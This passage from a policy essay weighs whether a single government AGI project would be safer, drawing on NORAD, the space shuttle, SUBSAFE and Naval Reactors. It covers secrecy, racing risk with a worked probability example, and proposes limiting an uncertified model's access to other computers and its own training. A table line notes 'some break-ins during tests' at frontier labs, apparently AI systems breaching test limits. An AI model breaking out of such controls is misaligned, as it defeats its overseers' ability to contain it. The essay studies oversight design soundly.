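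Secrecy would probably make reporting harder. A classified project's rules would divide knowledge into compartments, scattering it as Vaughan found it scattered at NASA. Staff would also need security clearances to keep their jobs. Federal rules forbid using clearances to retaliate, but under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts generally cannot review the merits of revoking one. Parnas resigned from the SDI panel in 1985 and published his reasons, but a researcher who found a dangerous behavior in a secret model could tell only cleared officials. The public might learn of it as late as it learned of the defect in the W47 warhead.

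Military users would add pressure to deploy the system early, especially in a crisis. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who judge whether an attack is under way stay separate from those who respond to it. An AGI project could similarly separate the people who judge whether a model is safe from the commanders who want to use it. The American procedure for launching nuclear weapons would be a poor model because one person makes the decision, though Gibbons notes that some other nuclear powers require more than one.

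### Whether one project would race less

Supporters of a single project argue that it would remove the race between labs. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) supports this idea with a mathematical model in which each team can gain speed by skipping precautions. In the model, a disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other or, more surprisingly, when they know how far the others have got. Aschenbrenner's hope of using a long lead for safety work rests on the same idea.

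By contrast, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought concluded in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that it is unclear whether a single project would reduce racing, because it would end the race among Western labs but could make China race harder. Chessen and Martell share that worry about China, and Harris and Harris accept much of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that five American labs and one Chinese project each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4 percent. If the five labs merge, only two projects remain, and the total risk falls to 4 percent. But the contest between two governments could make both projects less careful. If each project's risk rose to 5.9 percent, the total would return to 11.4 percent. Merging therefore reduces the danger only if each remaining project's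 risk stays below about three times its original level.

Nobody knows how much it would raise that risk. The example also leaves out that labs often share methods, and therefore mistakes, which makes separate labs look more dangerous than they are. Separate labs can also learn from one another's accidents before they repeat them. The Navy could restrict its submarines in 1963 because the Soviet Union gained little from a few months of shallower dives. A state AGI project would find it much harder to pause if its leaders believed that the first country to finish would win everything. Centralization would probably help most if it came with an agreement between the governments, and least if it were driven by fear of China.

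### What separated the good records from the bad

| Program | Who could stop work | Who had to prove their case | What happened to small failures | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979–1980 | Operators and commanders could cancel an alert | Nobody; the alert came first | Not recorded | Three false alarms, caught in minutes |
| Space shuttle, to 2003 | Managers who answered for the schedule | Engineers who objected | Reclassified as normal | Two of 113 flights lost |
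| SUBSAFE | Program manager, technical authority or safety office | Those who wanted the submarine at sea | Audited and taught to new staff | No certified submarine lost |
| Naval Reactors | An independent technical authority | Those who proposed a change | Reported up several channels | No reactor accident |
| Frontier labs, 2026 | Company leaders | Varies by company | Some published | No catastrophe; some break-ins during tests |

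Naval Reactors had a good safety record despite urgency, secrecy and a military purpose, so those conditions do not distinguish the good programs from the bad. In the good programs, the person who could waive a safety rule was not the person who had promised a delivery date. Those who wanted to go ahead had to show that it was safe, so missing data delayed the work instead of counting against the objection. Staff recorded and studied small failures even when they had caused no harm. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine without certification could still sail, but only at shallower depths. An AI project could similarly let an uncertified model answer researchers' questions but give it no access to other computers or to its own training.

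These arrangements are easiest to make before a project has a deadline. The Navy created SUBSAFE only after losing a crew, and NASA kept its safety staff dependent on the shuttle program even after losing a crew of its own. An AGI project could set up an independent technical authority within months. Giving that authority standards to enforce would take longer, because researchers would first have to learn which measurements show that a model is safe.
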